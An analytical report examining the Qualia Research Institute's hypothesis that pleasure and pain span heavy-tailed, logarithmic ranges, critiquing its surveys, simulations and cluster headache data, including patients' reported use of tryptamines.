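# The Qualia Research Institute on logarithmic scales of pleasure and pain, and its cluster headache campaign

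## The claim that pain ratings hide a much wider range, and the reasoning behind it

The Qualia Research Institute (QRI) is a San Francisco organisation that studies consciousness, particularly what makes some experiences feel good and others bad. Since 2019 it has argued that the worst pains and the best pleasures are far more intense than ordinary rating scales suggest. It applies this argument mainly to cluster headache, and in 2025 it launched ClusterFree, a campaign on the disorder.

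QRI uses "valence" to mean how good or bad an experience feels, from intense pain to intense pleasure. Doctors and survey researchers usually ask people to rate pain or happiness from 0 to 10. On a linear scale, each step adds the same amount of felt intensity, so an 8 is twice a 4. On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies felt intensity by the same factor, so the top few numbers cover most of the range. QRI also claims that the intensity of pleasure and pain follows a heavy-tailed distribution (its posts say "long-tailed"), in which extreme values are common enough to make up much of the total, as with wealth but not height. One such distribution is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the values follows a normal bell curve.

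Cluster headache causes repeated, very painful attacks on one side of the head, each lasting about 15 minutes to three hours. Health economists compare treatments in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each year of life by its quality. QRI argues that such measures don't account for the most extreme pain.

The argument appeared in August 2019 on Qualia Computing, the blog of QRI's Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, after two posts about cluster headaches. On 2 August, Qualia Computing's *Cluster Headache Frequency Follows a Long-Tail Distribution* (2019) described how unevenly attacks are distributed among patients. On 5 August, Qualia Computing's *Treating Cluster Headaches Using N,N-DMT and Other Tryptamines* (2019) proposed DMT, a psychedelic of the tryptamine family, as a treatment. On 10 August, Gómez-Emilsson's *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (2019) set out the general theory.

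### Two readings of Weber's law

The theory starts from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations. Under Weber's law, the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can detect, called the just-noticeable difference, is a constant fraction of the stimulus's intensity. Someone who cannot tell 100 grams from 105 grams cannot tell 200 from 210 either. In symbols, ΔI/I = C, where I is the intensity and ΔI is the just-noticeable difference. The law holds only over limited ranges, and the equation has no term for how strong the sensation feels.

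The nineteenth-century psychophysicist Gustav Fechner assumed that every just-noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation. Hardy, Wolff and Goodell (1947), in *Studies on Pain*, give the resulting formula as S = K log(I/I₀), where S is the sensation, K a constant and I₀ the weakest stimulus that produces any sensation. Gómez-Emilsson describes this as the senses compressing the signal before anyone feels it. On this account, which this report calls the compression reading, multiplying the stimulus by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount of feeling.

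He prefers another explanation, at least for valence. In it, the senses transmit the intensity of the stimulus more or less faithfully, the feeling itself grows multiplicatively, and people notice only proportional changes in what they feel. A severe pain could then worsen by more than the entire intensity of a mild pain, and the person feeling it might be unable to say with confidence that anything had changed.

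The idea is older than QRI. Psychophysicists know it as Brentano's or Ekman's law, and *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* derives a general form of it for loudness. Its consequences take a few lines to work out. Suppose each noticeable step raises the stimulus by a fraction c and the feeling by a fraction g. After n steps the stimulus is I₀(1 + c)ⁿ and the feeling is S₀(1 + g)ⁿ, where S₀ is the faintest sensation. Eliminating n gives

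S = S₀(I/I₀)ᵃ, with a = log(1 + g)/log(1 + c).

This is a power law, the form that the psychologist S. S. Stevens found when he asked people to judge the strength of sensations directly, as *On the difficulty to think in ratios* recounts. Weber's law does not include g, so the compression and multiplication readings predict exactly the same failures of detection, which is a problem for Gómez-Emilsson. *Short‐Term Nociceptive Memory*, for instance, describes an experiment in which people remembered and compared stimuli, and got 57% right for painful ones against 69% for painless ones. It attributes the difference to a given step between two stimuli being harder to detect when both are strong. That explanation fits both readings equally well, so the case for multiplication needs other evidence.

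### Brain activity and reports of extreme states

Part of Gómez-Emilsson's argument comes from neuroscience. Klaus and colleagues found in 2011 that neuronal avalanches in macaques, bursts of activity that spread through a network of cells, follow a heavy-tailed distribution: most are small and a few are huge. If felt intensity is proportional to neural activity, or to some power of it, then felt intensity should be heavy-tailed too. For example, a lognormal quantity raised to a power is still lognormal. Gómez-Emilsson (2022), in *Review of Log Scales*, also compares pain to mountain weather, where several factors multiply one another and occasionally produce an enormous avalanche. The mathematics behind this comparison is sound, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend towards the bell curve, so the product tends towards a lognormal distribution.

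The argument is weakest where it moves from brain activity to feeling. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023), a paper from QRI and the University of Derby, treats that step as conditional and notes that other researchers dispute the neural power laws. Its hypothesis is that felt pleasure and pain span at least a hundredfold range, and that the extremes occur often enough to matter for policy. *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity* describes a mismatch between how much pain different people reported and how active their brains looked in a scanner. Brain activity might still track pain within one person, but nobody has measured that relationship, so calling it "proportional" is a strong claim.

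There are also biological arguments against such a wide range. A neuron has to pause after it fires, which puts some limit on how intense an experience can get. Intense sensations presumably use energy, too, so evolution should have made pain only as strong as it needs to be to drive action. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* replies that the pause doesn't determine how high the limit is, and that a system that combines many sources of pain needs extra range for the rare occasions when they all occur at once. These replies show that the hypothesis is still possible, but they don't make it likely.

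The 2019 post relies more on reports of extreme states. Gómez-Emilsson begins with a smaller pain, the eight hours of burning skin he had after cutting a very hot pepper with bare hands. At its worst, he rated the pain a steady 4 out of 10, with moments of 5. The 5s seemed to him different in kind, as if scattered pinpricks had begun to pulse together. He then turns to much more extreme experiences, including the ecstatic states of absorption that Buddhist meditators call jhanas and the overwhelming joy that some patients with temporal lobe epilepsy feel during seizures. People who had taken 5-MeO-DMT, a powerful psychedelic, usually told him that the experience was at least 100 times as intense as everyday life, though they were describing the intensity of consciousness, not how good it felt.

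The numbers in such testimony are hard to interpret. Gómez-Emilsson quotes a Dostoevsky character, probably speaking for the author, who says that one would give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss before a seizure. Taken as a measurement, this makes those seconds tens of millions of times as valuable as ordinary ones, far beyond anything QRI claims.

Some sceptics cannot imagine a pain a hundred times worse than a bad one. Gómez-Emilsson answers that people can only imagine things from their present state of mind. Explaining extreme bliss to someone who feels no pleasure is like explaining colour to someone born without colour vision. This seems a fair reply, but it also weakens the witnesses' figures, because they were back in an ordinary state when they gave them and were comparing that state with a memory. Their reports are decent evidence that extremes take people by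 surprise, but much weaker evidence for any particular multiple.

### What two logarithmic scales imply

Two existing pain scales have explicit multipliers. Justin Schmidt, an entomologist, was stung by more than 80 species of ants, bees and wasps and rated the pain on a four-point scale. Gómez-Emilsson quotes him telling an interviewer that each number was equal to about ten of the number before, so ten honey bee stings (a 2) would equal one harvester ant sting (a 3), and ten harvester ant stings would equal one bullet ant sting (a 4). A 4 is then about 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, times as painful as a 1.

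People with cluster headache rate their pain on the KIP scale, which runs from 0 (no pain) to 10 (screaming, head-banging and a trip to the emergency room). The patient organisation Cluster Busters says a 10 is ten times as intense as a 5. If every step multiplies the intensity by the same factor r, then r⁵ = 10 and r is about 1.58. There are nine steps from 1 to 10, so a 10 would be r⁹, or about 63, times as intense as a 1.

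| Scale | Each step | Top rating against the middle | Top rating against a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0–10 | adds one unit | 10 is 2 times a 5 | 10 times |
| KIP, 0–10 | multiplies by about 1.6 | 10 is 10 times a 5 | about 63 times |
| Schmidt, 1–4 | multiplies by 10 | 4 is 100 times a 2 | 1,000 times |

Both scales are logarithmic, yet one implies a range about sixteen times as wide as the other. The narrower one belongs to cluster headache, QRI's own central case, and on this arithmetic it falls short of the hundredfold minimum in the 2023 hypothesis. One could stretch it by counting pains fainter than a KIP 1, but then the answer depends on how faint a pain one is willing to count. (The 0 is no help, since no amount of dividing by 1.58 ever reaches zero.)

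It is also unclear what the multipliers measure. Schmidt introduced his with "I kind of tell people", and he was comparing numbers of stings. Ten bee stings might equal one ant sting in total unpleasantness even if the ant sting never feels ten times as intense. The steps of the KIP scale describe behaviour, such as pacing or being unable to sleep, and the multiplying rule is separate from those descriptions. A logarithmic layout also doesn't always reflect a belief about extremes. The Gracely Box Scale, a research tool, spaces its verbal labels logarithmically so that people can rate weak sensations accurately, according to *Development of a computerized 2D rating scale for continuous and simultaneous evaluation*.

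### Plant's objection

Michael Plant, who works on measuring happiness at the Happier Lives Institute, replied to the post about three months after it appeared. He thought it had conflated two claims. The first is that people use the numbers logarithmically when they rate pleasure or pain. The second is that the best and worst experiences are many times more intense than people who have not had them suppose. Plant said that QRI's practical advice needs only the second claim, which could be true even if everyone used rating scales perfectly linearly. If the heaviest building in the world weighs a thousand times what most people think, he argued, that shows they are badly informed about buildings, but not that they report weights on a logarithmic scale.

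Plant then went through the evidence for the reporting claim and found almost none. Schmidt designed his scale to be logarithmic, so it doesn't show what a patient means by "7". To use such a scale, a person would already need some sense of how many times worse one pain is than another, and anyone with that sense could give a linear rating instead. A cooperative speaker would also choose linear ratings, since they are the easiest for a listener to interpret. Plant called Weber's law a red herring because it relates a physical stimulus to a perception, whereas the dispute is about how a feeling relates to the number someone gives for it.

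Gómez-Emilsson conceded that he had not separated the two claims clearly. He agreed that the one about extremes matters more, and that it is enough by itself to challenge how charities set priorities. He still defended the claim about reporting, on several grounds:

- A scale built to be logarithmic would fill up to its top number only if experiences really differed by that much.
- Neural activity is lognormal, so felt intensity should be lognormal as well, given the assumption that the one is roughly proportional to the other.
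- QRI's pilot survey of 97 people fitted a lognormal world better than a normal one.
- Weber's law is relevant because it applies to feelings as well as stimuli. If people can tell that a pain has got worse only when it is, say, 10% worse, they will naturally put the numbers of a scale at multiplicative intervals.
- A linear scale would run out of room. It could not accommodate a broken bone, let alone a cluster headache.

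The argument from full scales does not work. Schmidt could fill every number on his scale because he could tell four grades of sting apart, and he could have done this whether each grade was ten times as painful as the last or one and a half times. The neural argument still depends on the link between neural activity and feeling, which has not been measured.

The reply on Weber's law is better, and it answers the charge of irrelevance. But it assumes that feelings grow by multiplication and that people rate pain by counting noticeable steps, and Plant's point about cooperative speakers gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. The last of the five may be the best. If people rate a broken bone at 7 or 8, and a cluster headache is tens of times worse, then the top of the scale must be compressed. But this uses the claim about extremes to support the claim about reporting, so the claim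 about reporting can't also be used to support the claim about extremes. Another possible explanation is that people who have never had a cluster headache put "worst imaginable" in the wrong place and use the scale linearly up to that point.

By 2023 QRI had moved somewhat closer to Plant's position. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* proposes a "kinked" scale that is roughly linear up to 8 or 9, with a tenfold range or more compressed above that. It compares this to a child who is counting to ten, isn't ready to stop, and so adds nine and a half, then nine and three quarters. The paper also cites a pilot study by Plant's institute in which 56% of participants said they used a 0–10 scale linearly. But the question was about life satisfaction, not pain, and 56% is too small a majority to be conclusive. A kink would leave everyday ratings more or less accurate, so this is a much weaker claim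 than the one in the 2019 post.

### Counting noticeable steps

Another objection is that the ratio of the worst pain to the mildest depends on what counts as mildest, as the KIP scale showed. Similarly, the same objects span more powers of ten when measured to the nearest millimetre than to the nearest metre. A hundredfold range of pain might therefore reflect how the pain was measured rather than what the person felt. A change of units alone can't explain the range, because it leaves ratios the same. A mountain is the same number of times taller than a house in feet as in metres.

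*The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* answers with a thought experiment called the "integer experience test". Starting with a participant in a neutral state, an experimenter adds pain in tiny amounts until the participant notices a difference, then counts one point. The experimenter repeats this until the participant loses consciousness or stops noticing any change. The test assumes only that experiences vary in intensity and that people are not infinitely sensitive to the variation. It compares each participant's pain only with their own earlier pain, not with anyone else's. The final score would be higher if the hypothesis were true than if it were false, and the paper concludes that a world where it is true would really feel different from one where it is false.

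This answers the crude objection, because the number of pains a person can tell apart is a fact about that person, whatever the markings on the scale. But the score may not measure the *range* of pain. A score of 100 means a hundredfold range only if every step adds the same amount of feeling. That is Fechner's assumption, the basis of the compression reading that Gómez-Emilsson rejected in 2019. He rejected it again in the 2022 review, where he argues that each noticeable step of pain multiplies the feeling by a constant, like the doubling grains of rice on a chessboard. If he is right, the score badly understates the range. At 10% a step, about 24 steps make a tenfold range and about 48 make a hundredfold one. The test cannot measure the percentage, because its only unit is the step. Nizami makes the general point in *Sensation-growth equations for non-zero threshold sensation* that just-noticeable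 differences in sensation exist but nobody can quantify them.

According to the 2023 paper, the test cannot be carried out physically, but Hardy and colleagues came close to doing so for one kind of pain in 1947. The three researchers took turns exposing their foreheads to three-second bursts of radiant heat. They used their forearms for the strongest bursts because blisters there were easier to look after. They could detect a 3% change in the heat near the pain threshold, but near the top of the range the change had to be 29%. Beyond a certain intensity, more heat caused no more pain. They counted 21 noticeable steps in pain between the threshold and this ceiling.

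If the steps are equal, the worst of these pains was 21 times as strong as the faintest, which is more than the tenfold range of a linear scale but well below a hundredfold. If each step multiplies the feeling by 1.1, the range is about sevenfold. To reach a hundredfold in 21 steps, each step would have to increase the feeling by nearly 25%.

Hardy, Wolff and Goodell (1948), in *Studies on Pain*, then tested whether the steps were equal. They gave people a strong standard pain, 16 steps above the threshold, followed by weaker ones in random order, and asked what fraction of the standard each one was. On average, both the three experimenters and 70 medical students rated a pain 8 steps above the threshold about half as strong as the standard, though the students' ratings varied more. If the 21 steps had spanned a hundredfold range, with each step multiplying the pain by the same factor, that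 pain should have felt about a sixth as strong. Growth of 10% a step would be harder to rule out, but it would produce only a sevenfold range, which is too small to support QRI's claim. Fechner's assumption that the steps are equal seems to hold for heat on the skin, though Hardy, Wolff and Goodell note that it fails for loudness and so isn't a general law.

How much this counts against QRI is debatable. People find ratios difficult, and the subjects may have treated "what fraction?" as a question about position on a scale. The method has also long been disputed. *Discrediting the “Discrediting” of Psychophysics* (Nizami and Barnes, 2022) challenges the received view that the physician H. K. Beecher discredited the 1947 scale within a few years. The worst pain that a few seconds of heat on a patch of skin can cause may also be far milder than the worst pain of a cluster headache. There is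 a hint of this in the 1948 paper. In earlier work, the same laboratory had used a scale on which ten meant the worst pain the subject had ever felt. Subjects rated the strongest heat 11 or 12, having found that pain could be worse than they had imagined.

The most important limitation is that Hardy and colleagues deliberately measured only the intensity of the sensation. They told their subjects to leave aside overall distress, which depends on how long a pain may last, how much of the body it involves and what it might mean. Valence, as QRI uses the word, is closer to distress. It could grow exponentially while the sensation increases in equal steps, and counting noticeable differences in heat would not detect that.

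## A survey of people's best and worst experiences

In 2019 QRI ran a small survey to see whether people's most extreme experiences are far more intense than the rest, as its theory predicts. Gómez-Emilsson recruited 110 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks, and paid each of them $1.75. They named their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences, rated each from 0 to 10, and wrote a short account of the best and the worst. They also gave "described ratios", direct estimates of how many times better or worse one experience was than another. Thirteen responses seemed to come from bots, including one that gave advice on writing a personal essay as its "best experience". Gómez-Emilsson discarded these and analysed the other 97.

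He made three predictions about a lognormal world. People would call their worst experience much worse than their second worst, perhaps by several times. A few categories would account for most of the answers, perhaps 80%. People who had been through the same two experiences would usually agree about which was worse.

### What people named

These were some of the most common answers, with their average ratings:

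| Pleasure | Mentions | Average | Pain | Mentions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling in love | 42 | 8.68 | Father's death | 19 | 8.53 |
| Birth of children | 41 | 9.19 | Childbirth | 16 | 7.94 |
| Marriage | 21 | 8.70 | Grandmother's death | 13 | 8.12 |
| Sex | 19 | 8.72 | Mother's death | 11 | 9.40 |
| College graduation | 13 | 7.73 | Car accident | 9 | 8.42 |
| Orgasm | 11 | 8.24 | Romantic break-up | 9 | 7.11 |
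| Alcohol | 8 | 6.84 | Kidney stone | 9 | 5.97 |
| Vacation | 6 | 9.12 | Migraine | 9 | 5.36 |

Some of the averages look odd. For example, people rated kidney stones as milder than break-ups on average. Ratings for kidney stones and migraines varied widely, with some as low as 1.1, and Gómez-Emilsson could not tell whether the low ratings were errors or reflected mild cases. Each average also combines ratings of people's worst, second worst and third worst experiences.

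He admitted several faults in the design. The survey did not specify a time scale, so respondents could have been thinking of the worst minute of their lives or the worst month. It also did not separate physical from emotional pain, so one person may have rated a year of grief over a mother's death while another rated an afternoon with a kidney stone. In the question comparing the second and third worst pains, he had left "better" where he meant "worse", so he ignored the answers.

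Gómez-Emilsson thought that the categories fitted his second prediction, but his own counts support this only for pleasure. The 97 people gave 291 answers about pleasure and 291 about pain. The 27 most common of the 77 pleasure categories cover 80% of the answers, but for pain it takes 66 of the 124 categories, more than half. The count also depends on how he labelled the answers. He listed broken arms, legs, noses and so on separately, and together they have 41 mentions, more than twice as many as a father's death. Common events will also get more mentions than rare ones, however intense the rare ones are, and cluster headache had two mentions.

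### Agreement between people

To test the third prediction, Gómez-Emilsson drew an arrow between two experiences whenever respondents had ranked one above the other. He then looked at triads, sets of three experiences with an arrow between each pair. A triad is consistent if, say, childbirth ranks above a broken arm, a broken arm above a migraine, and childbirth above a migraine. If the migraine ranks above childbirth instead, the triad is a loop.

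The pain rankings contained 105 consistent triads and 3 loops, and the pleasure rankings contained 98 consistent triads and 9 loops. But much of this consistency came from within individual people's rankings, because anyone who lists three experiences in order creates a consistent triad. When Gómez-Emilsson kept only the pairs that appeared at least twice and dropped ties, he had 2 consistent triads and 1 loop for pain, and 1 consistent triad and no loops for pleasure. He concluded that there was too little data for the test.

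Chance would have produced much the same result. Three arrows can point in eight ways, six consistent and two loops, so random arrows give on average three consistent triads for every loop. The combined total here has exactly that ratio. Gómez-Emilsson also fed the rankings into TrueSkill, an algorithm that ranks Xbox players, but it would have produced an overall ranking whether or not people agreed.

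### The 2023 reanalysis

Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy returned to the data in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, which appeared in the journal *Frontiers in Psychology*. They derived five predictions from the hypothesis:

1. Most people with varied lives should describe their most intense experience as over 100 times as intense as their mildest.
2. The most intense experience should exceed the average one by a larger factor than the average one exceeds the mildest.
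3. The most intense experience should stand well above the second most intense.
4. People's answers should fit a heavy-tailed distribution better than a narrow one.
5. People should describe a wide span between the mildest and most intense experiences they can imagine.

The survey could test only the third and fourth. Testing the first would have been much more direct, but the two authors doubted that people could judge mild or average experiences reliably.

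They also had to decide what to do with confusing answers. Some people had written that their worst pain was "zero times" or half as bad as the second worst. Others wrote "one time", which could mean "equally bad" or "twice as bad". Removing these, along with ratios of 100 or more, left clean samples of 77 for pain and 77 for pleasure. (The 2019 post quotes the pleasure question back to front, asking how many times better the second-best experience was than the best. This may be a slip in the post, but if respondents saw that version, it would help explain why seven of them gave pleasure ratios between zero and one.)

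The median described ratio was 2 for both pain and pleasure. The middle half of the answers ran from 1.5 to 5 for pain and from 1.5 to 3.5 for pleasure. The median was also 2 in larger samples that included most of the ambiguous answers, interpreted in the way least favourable to the hypothesis, so it does not depend on the data cleaning.

The result may depend on the question's wording, though. Asking "How many times worse?" encourages people to answer with a whole number, and the smallest whole number that indicates a difference is two. Someone who thought one pain was 20% worse than another would have had to write "1.2 times". Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that future surveys include examples, so that people feel able to report small increases. They also describe the respondents as highly educated, citing their "master's qualification". According to the 2019 post, this was a Mechanical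 Turk badge for a good record of completed tasks, and Gómez-Emilsson had required it for only 90 of the 110 responses.

The authors compared the described ratios with the 0–10 ratings. If someone rates two pains 10 and 8 on a linear scale, the first should be 1.25 times as intense. Most respondents described a higher ratio than their ratings implied (88% for pleasure and 86% for pain). But when cleaning the data, the authors had already removed people who wrote "one time" while giving clearly different ratings. If these people meant "no difference", their described ratios were lower than their ratings implied, and including them would reduce both figures to about 77%.

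That is still a large majority, and it is probably the survey's best evidence that ratings near the top of the scale don't reflect how many times more intense one experience felt than another. The scale left little room for a large ratio between the top ratings. The median rating was 9.6 for the worst pain and 8.0 for the second worst. Someone who rated their worst pain 9.6 and thought it twice as bad as the next would have had to rate the next 4.8, a low score for the second-worst pain of a lifetime.

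### From twice as bad to a hundredfold

*The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* gets from a ratio of 2 to a hundredfold range by counting equal steps. It estimates that about six steps would span the range if each experience is twice as intense as the one below, or about ten if the ratio is 1.5. These counts are slightly low, since six doublings multiply intensity by only 64 and ten steps of 1.5 by only 58. The larger problem is that the paper assumes the ratio stays the same all the way down.

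In a lognormal distribution, the ratios between successive experiences tend to shrink further down the list, because extreme values are sparse and lower values are closer together. Suppose a person recalls 1,000 experiences from a lognormal distribution in which the worst is typically twice as bad as the second worst. The second worst will typically be about 1.4 times as bad as the third, and the third about 1.3 times as bad as the fourth. The worst will be about ten times as bad as the experience six places below it, not 64 times, as it would be if each experience were twice as bad as the next. A hundredfold difference takes about 35 places. The full range in this example still exceeds a hundredfold, but only because the example assumes a lognormal distribution.

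The paper also argues that, whatever the shape of the distribution, the top two experiences will be much further apart on average if people draw them from a scale with a million steps than from one with ten. But with a uniform distribution, where every value is equally likely, ten random draws give an average ratio of about 1.1 between the top two on either scale. The ratio depends on how thinly values are spread near the top, so someone can infer the range from a ratio of 2 only if they already know the shape of the distribution.

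### The simulations

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy tried to establish the shape by simulation, as Gómez-Emilsson had in 2019. In the 2019 simulation, he imagined a 45-year-old who has lived about 17,000 days and drew the pain of each day from a lognormal distribution. He set the log standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm of pain, at 5. This setting determines how heavy the tail is.

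This reproduces the survey well. The median ratio of the worst day to the second worst is about 2.4, and the middle half of the ratios fall between about 1.4 and 5.4, close to the survey's 1.5 to 5 for pain. A normal distribution gave him ratios no higher than about 1.3, although he conceded that other settings might raise them.

But the same model implies that the worst of the 17,000 days would typically be about 360 million times as painful as the median day, and nearly 600,000 times as painful as a day bad enough to come only once in ten. Even Schmidt's sting scale spans only a factor of 1,000. Nobody at QRI claims a range close to 360 million, so a good fit to the ratios is not enough to make the model credible.

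The 2023 simulations used a log standard deviation of 1, which is much more reasonable, and modeled people who recall 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. But this setting makes the ratios too small. For each number of experiences, the table gives the typical ratio, the log standard deviation that would raise it to 2, and what that deviation would mean for the worst experience. The last row uses the 17,000 days from the 2019 model.

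| Experiences recalled | Typical top-two ratio at a log standard deviation of 1 | Log standard deviation needed for a ratio of 2 | Worst experience against the median one at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 12 times |
| 100 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 600 times |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 40,000 times |
| 17,000 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 8 million times |

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy report that the lognormal curve was closest to the survey when simulated people recalled 1,000 experiences. But only about a quarter of those simulated people have a ratio above 1.5, while about three quarters of survey respondents gave 1.5 or more. The charts don't show this difference because Gómez-Emilsson and Percy rescaled each set of ratios so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. The survey's pleasure ratios ran from 1 to 99, which puts the middle respondent at about 0.01 on the chart. The middle simulated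 person is at roughly 0.05 under the lognormal distribution and 0.1 under the normal one. The lognormal curve does look closer to the survey, but the chart compares only how lopsided each set of ratios is, not how large the ratios are.

The authors acknowledge that a higher log standard deviation would improve the fit. As the table shows, it would also widen the range enormously unless people were comparing only a handful of experiences. With ten experiences, a typical ratio of 2 makes the worst about 160 times as intense as the mildest, which is close to the hypothesized range. With 1,000, the same ratio implies a range that is very hard to believe. The survey did not ask people how many experiences they had considered, so its results don't show which case applies. People may also have exaggerated.

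### Evidence that people use scales linearly

In its summary of a 2020 paper by Plant, his Happier Lives Institute concludes that rating scales in general are best treated as linear and comparable between people "unless and until other evidence suggests otherwise". Besides the point about cooperative speakers, Plant argued that people use scales roughly linearly for things that researchers can check, such as distance and income. Plant's *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* later offered another "tentative defence" of the same assumption.

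The institute's survey evidence comes from *Can we trust wellbeing surveys* (Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues, 2023), a pilot with 128 people in Britain in which 56% said they used the scale linearly. In one exercise, people rated the width of angles of 20, 80 and 140 degrees on a scale from 0 to 10. The average ratings were 2.2, 4.3 and 7.3, so the second step was somewhat larger than the first. With three circles of evenly increasing darkness, the second step was smaller than the first. Samuelsson and colleagues describe their evidence for approximate linearity as tentative.

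These findings provide little evidence about extreme pain. In the pilot, no one rated their satisfaction with life at 0, 1 or 10, while QRI's respondents were mostly rating experiences between 8 and 10. The "kinked" scale, compressed only at the top, is therefore consistent with both sets of results. But neither survey really tests it, because nobody has asked the same people about both ordinary and extreme experiences.

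A larger study puts some limits on how sharp a kink could be, at least for ordinary ratings. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, surveyed 1,268 people in Britain and measured how far their use of scales departed from linearity. A score of 0 means that all the steps are equal, and a score of 1 means that a single step contains the entire range. (Kaiser also worked on the 2023 pilot, so the two studies are not fully independent.) They used four methods:

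- They told half the respondents to treat the life satisfaction scale as linear, and compared their answers with everyone else's.
- They asked people to rate how tall they were, then asked for their actual height.
- They did the same with weight.
- They let people draw their own use of the life satisfaction scale with sliders. On this test, 42% drew it as linear.

The scores ranged from 0.105 to 0.151, and Kaiser and Lepinteur consider anything above 0.3 unlikely. The methods gave different results for where the larger steps were. For height, the steps from 8 to 10 represented larger differences than the lower steps, as expected if there is a kink, but in the comparison of life satisfaction answers, the larger steps were at the bottom.

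The same formula can be applied to QRI's proposal. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy advise analysts to check whether their conclusions would hold if the move from 8 to 10 covered as much feeling as the move from 0 to 8. That scale scores 0.25, higher than any of the four estimates but still below 0.3. If a 10 were ten times as intense as a 9, with equal steps below, the score would be about 0.89. People clearly don't use life satisfaction scales like that, but they might use pain scales that way, particularly if they have never felt the pains that belong at the top.

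Even slight departures from linearity could matter for charities and governments. Kaiser and Lepinteur reanalysed published research on wellbeing and found that plausible departures seldom changed whether unemployment or income seemed good or bad for people, but could change the size of one effect relative to the other by a factor of ten. This supports QRI's warning against simply averaging ratings, even if the range of experience is less than hundredfold.

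*The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* calls for a larger survey, with the ratio and rating questions in random order and a check on whether respondents tend to exaggerate. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a survey, or a replication or detailed critique of the 2023 paper. The original data are public and include people's ratios for their second and third best pleasures, which the paper does not report. Comparing those with the ratios for the top two would be an easy way to check whether the steps stay equal further down the ranking.

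## What cluster headache patients report, and what clinical studies add

QRI applies its argument about extremes to how often people suffer as well as how intensely. If a small share of cluster headache patients have most of the attacks, then treating those patients would prevent most of the pain. QRI's evidence that attacks are this unevenly distributed is a survey that Harlan Stewart ran in 2019, mainly to find out why patients did or didn't use psychedelics. He advertised it in Facebook groups and subreddits for people with the disorder and received 371 responses, which QRI analysed.

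### How unevenly the attacks fall

Stewart asked people how many cluster headaches they had in a typical year, and 270 gave an answer that Gómez-Emilsson could turn into a number. He replaced ranges with their midpoints and counted "500+" as 500. The median was 70 attacks a year, and the 90th percentile was 730, or two a day. The top 20% of respondents reported 83% of the attacks. The pattern was the same when he kept only the answers given as plain numbers.

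The published percentages support the headline claim that 5% of sufferers have more than half of all attacks, since the bottom 95% had 43%, which leaves 57% for the top 5%. But most of that 57% comes from the top 2%, about five respondents. The percentiles imply a total of roughly 100,000 attacks a year, of which these five reported some 45,000, an average of around 24 a day each. One respondent seems to have answered 25,000, a quarter of the total. Even if each attack lasted only 15 minutes, this person would spend 17 hours a day in pain. Gómez-Emilsson also doubted the highest answers, and suggested that this respondent had given a lifetime total. He left the top 20 answers out of some charts but kept them in the percentages.

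The diagnostic criteria in the International Classification of Headache Disorders (ICHD-3) allow between one attack every other day and eight a day. A British psilocybin study advertised by Leeds Teaching Hospitals (2024) has the same upper limit. The table shows estimates of how the headline figure would change if answers were capped at eight attacks a day, or if the five highest answers were left out.

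| Share of all attacks | As published | Capped at eight a day | Without the five highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of respondents | 57% | about 38% | about 32% |
| Top 20% of respondents | 83% | about 75% | about 72% |

The attacks are still very unevenly distributed, but the top 5% now have less than half of them. Even the cap is high, because it allows eight attacks a day all year round. According to ICHD-3, only 10–15% of patients have the chronic form, which has no long breaks. The rest have the episodic form, with bouts of weeks or months separated by remissions that usually last months or years.

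Gómez-Emilsson also noted that the answers looked close to lognormal. But a lognormal curve that fits the middle of the data would put about 2% of patients above eight attacks a day, so it can't be accurate for the highest attack rates.

A reader of the post objected that people in online support groups probably have more attacks than other patients. Gómez-Emilsson agreed that the sample was unrepresentative, but argued that this could not have created the heavy tail. The tail of a normal distribution falls off so quickly that it would stay thin even if the chance of responding grew exponentially with the number of attacks.

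He is right about that, but few people would expect attack counts to follow a normal distribution. If the true distribution is instead lognormal and as wide as the survey's, and someone with twice as many attacks is twice as likely to respond, the sample will have the same shape as the population. The top 5% will then have the same share of attacks, but the median will be about 25 times too high. If the chance of responding grows only with the square root of the attack count, the median will still be about five times too high. The survey is therefore decent evidence that a minority of patients have most of the attacks, but poor evidence of how many a typical patient has. In a large series mentioned in ICHD-3, a quarter of patients only ever had one bout, and such people have little reason to stay in a support group.

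### What users of tryptamines said

About 20% of the respondents, probably between 54 and 74 people, treated their headaches with tryptamines, which in this survey included LSD. Asked to rate how well the drugs worked from 0 to 5, 68% chose 4 or 5, including 24% who chose 5, meaning the drugs had "completely eliminated" their cluster headaches. Only 30% of non-users expected tryptamines to work. Gómez-Emilsson thought this gap showed that outreach could persuade more patients to try them. However, non-users also complained that the drugs were hard to get, and about half were very worried about the law.

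The gap is hard to interpret because the two groups answered different questions. Users said whether the drugs had worked for them, while non-users said whether the drugs "could be effective", which someone might answer with a 2 or 3 because they didn't know. The survey also had no category for people who had tried tryptamines and stopped. They counted as non-users, so the people most likely to have had a bad result were missing from the 68%. Gómez-Emilsson accepted this criticism when a reader raised it, and added that some people stop because they lose access or fear prosecution, which would not bias the figure in the same way.

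There was no control group, and cluster headaches often go away by themselves. Patients are most likely to try an illegal drug when their attacks are at their worst. If the bout then ends when it would have anyway, they will naturally credit the drug.

Users also had more attacks than non-users. The averages of the logarithms were 4.73 and 4.10, a difference the post calls very slight and of little practical relevance. These correspond to about 113 and 60 attacks a year, so the typical user had nearly twice as many. This makes it more likely that users had turned to tryptamines during a bad spell. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the drugs eliminate attacks, unless users were describing a typical year before treatment, and nobody asked whether they were.

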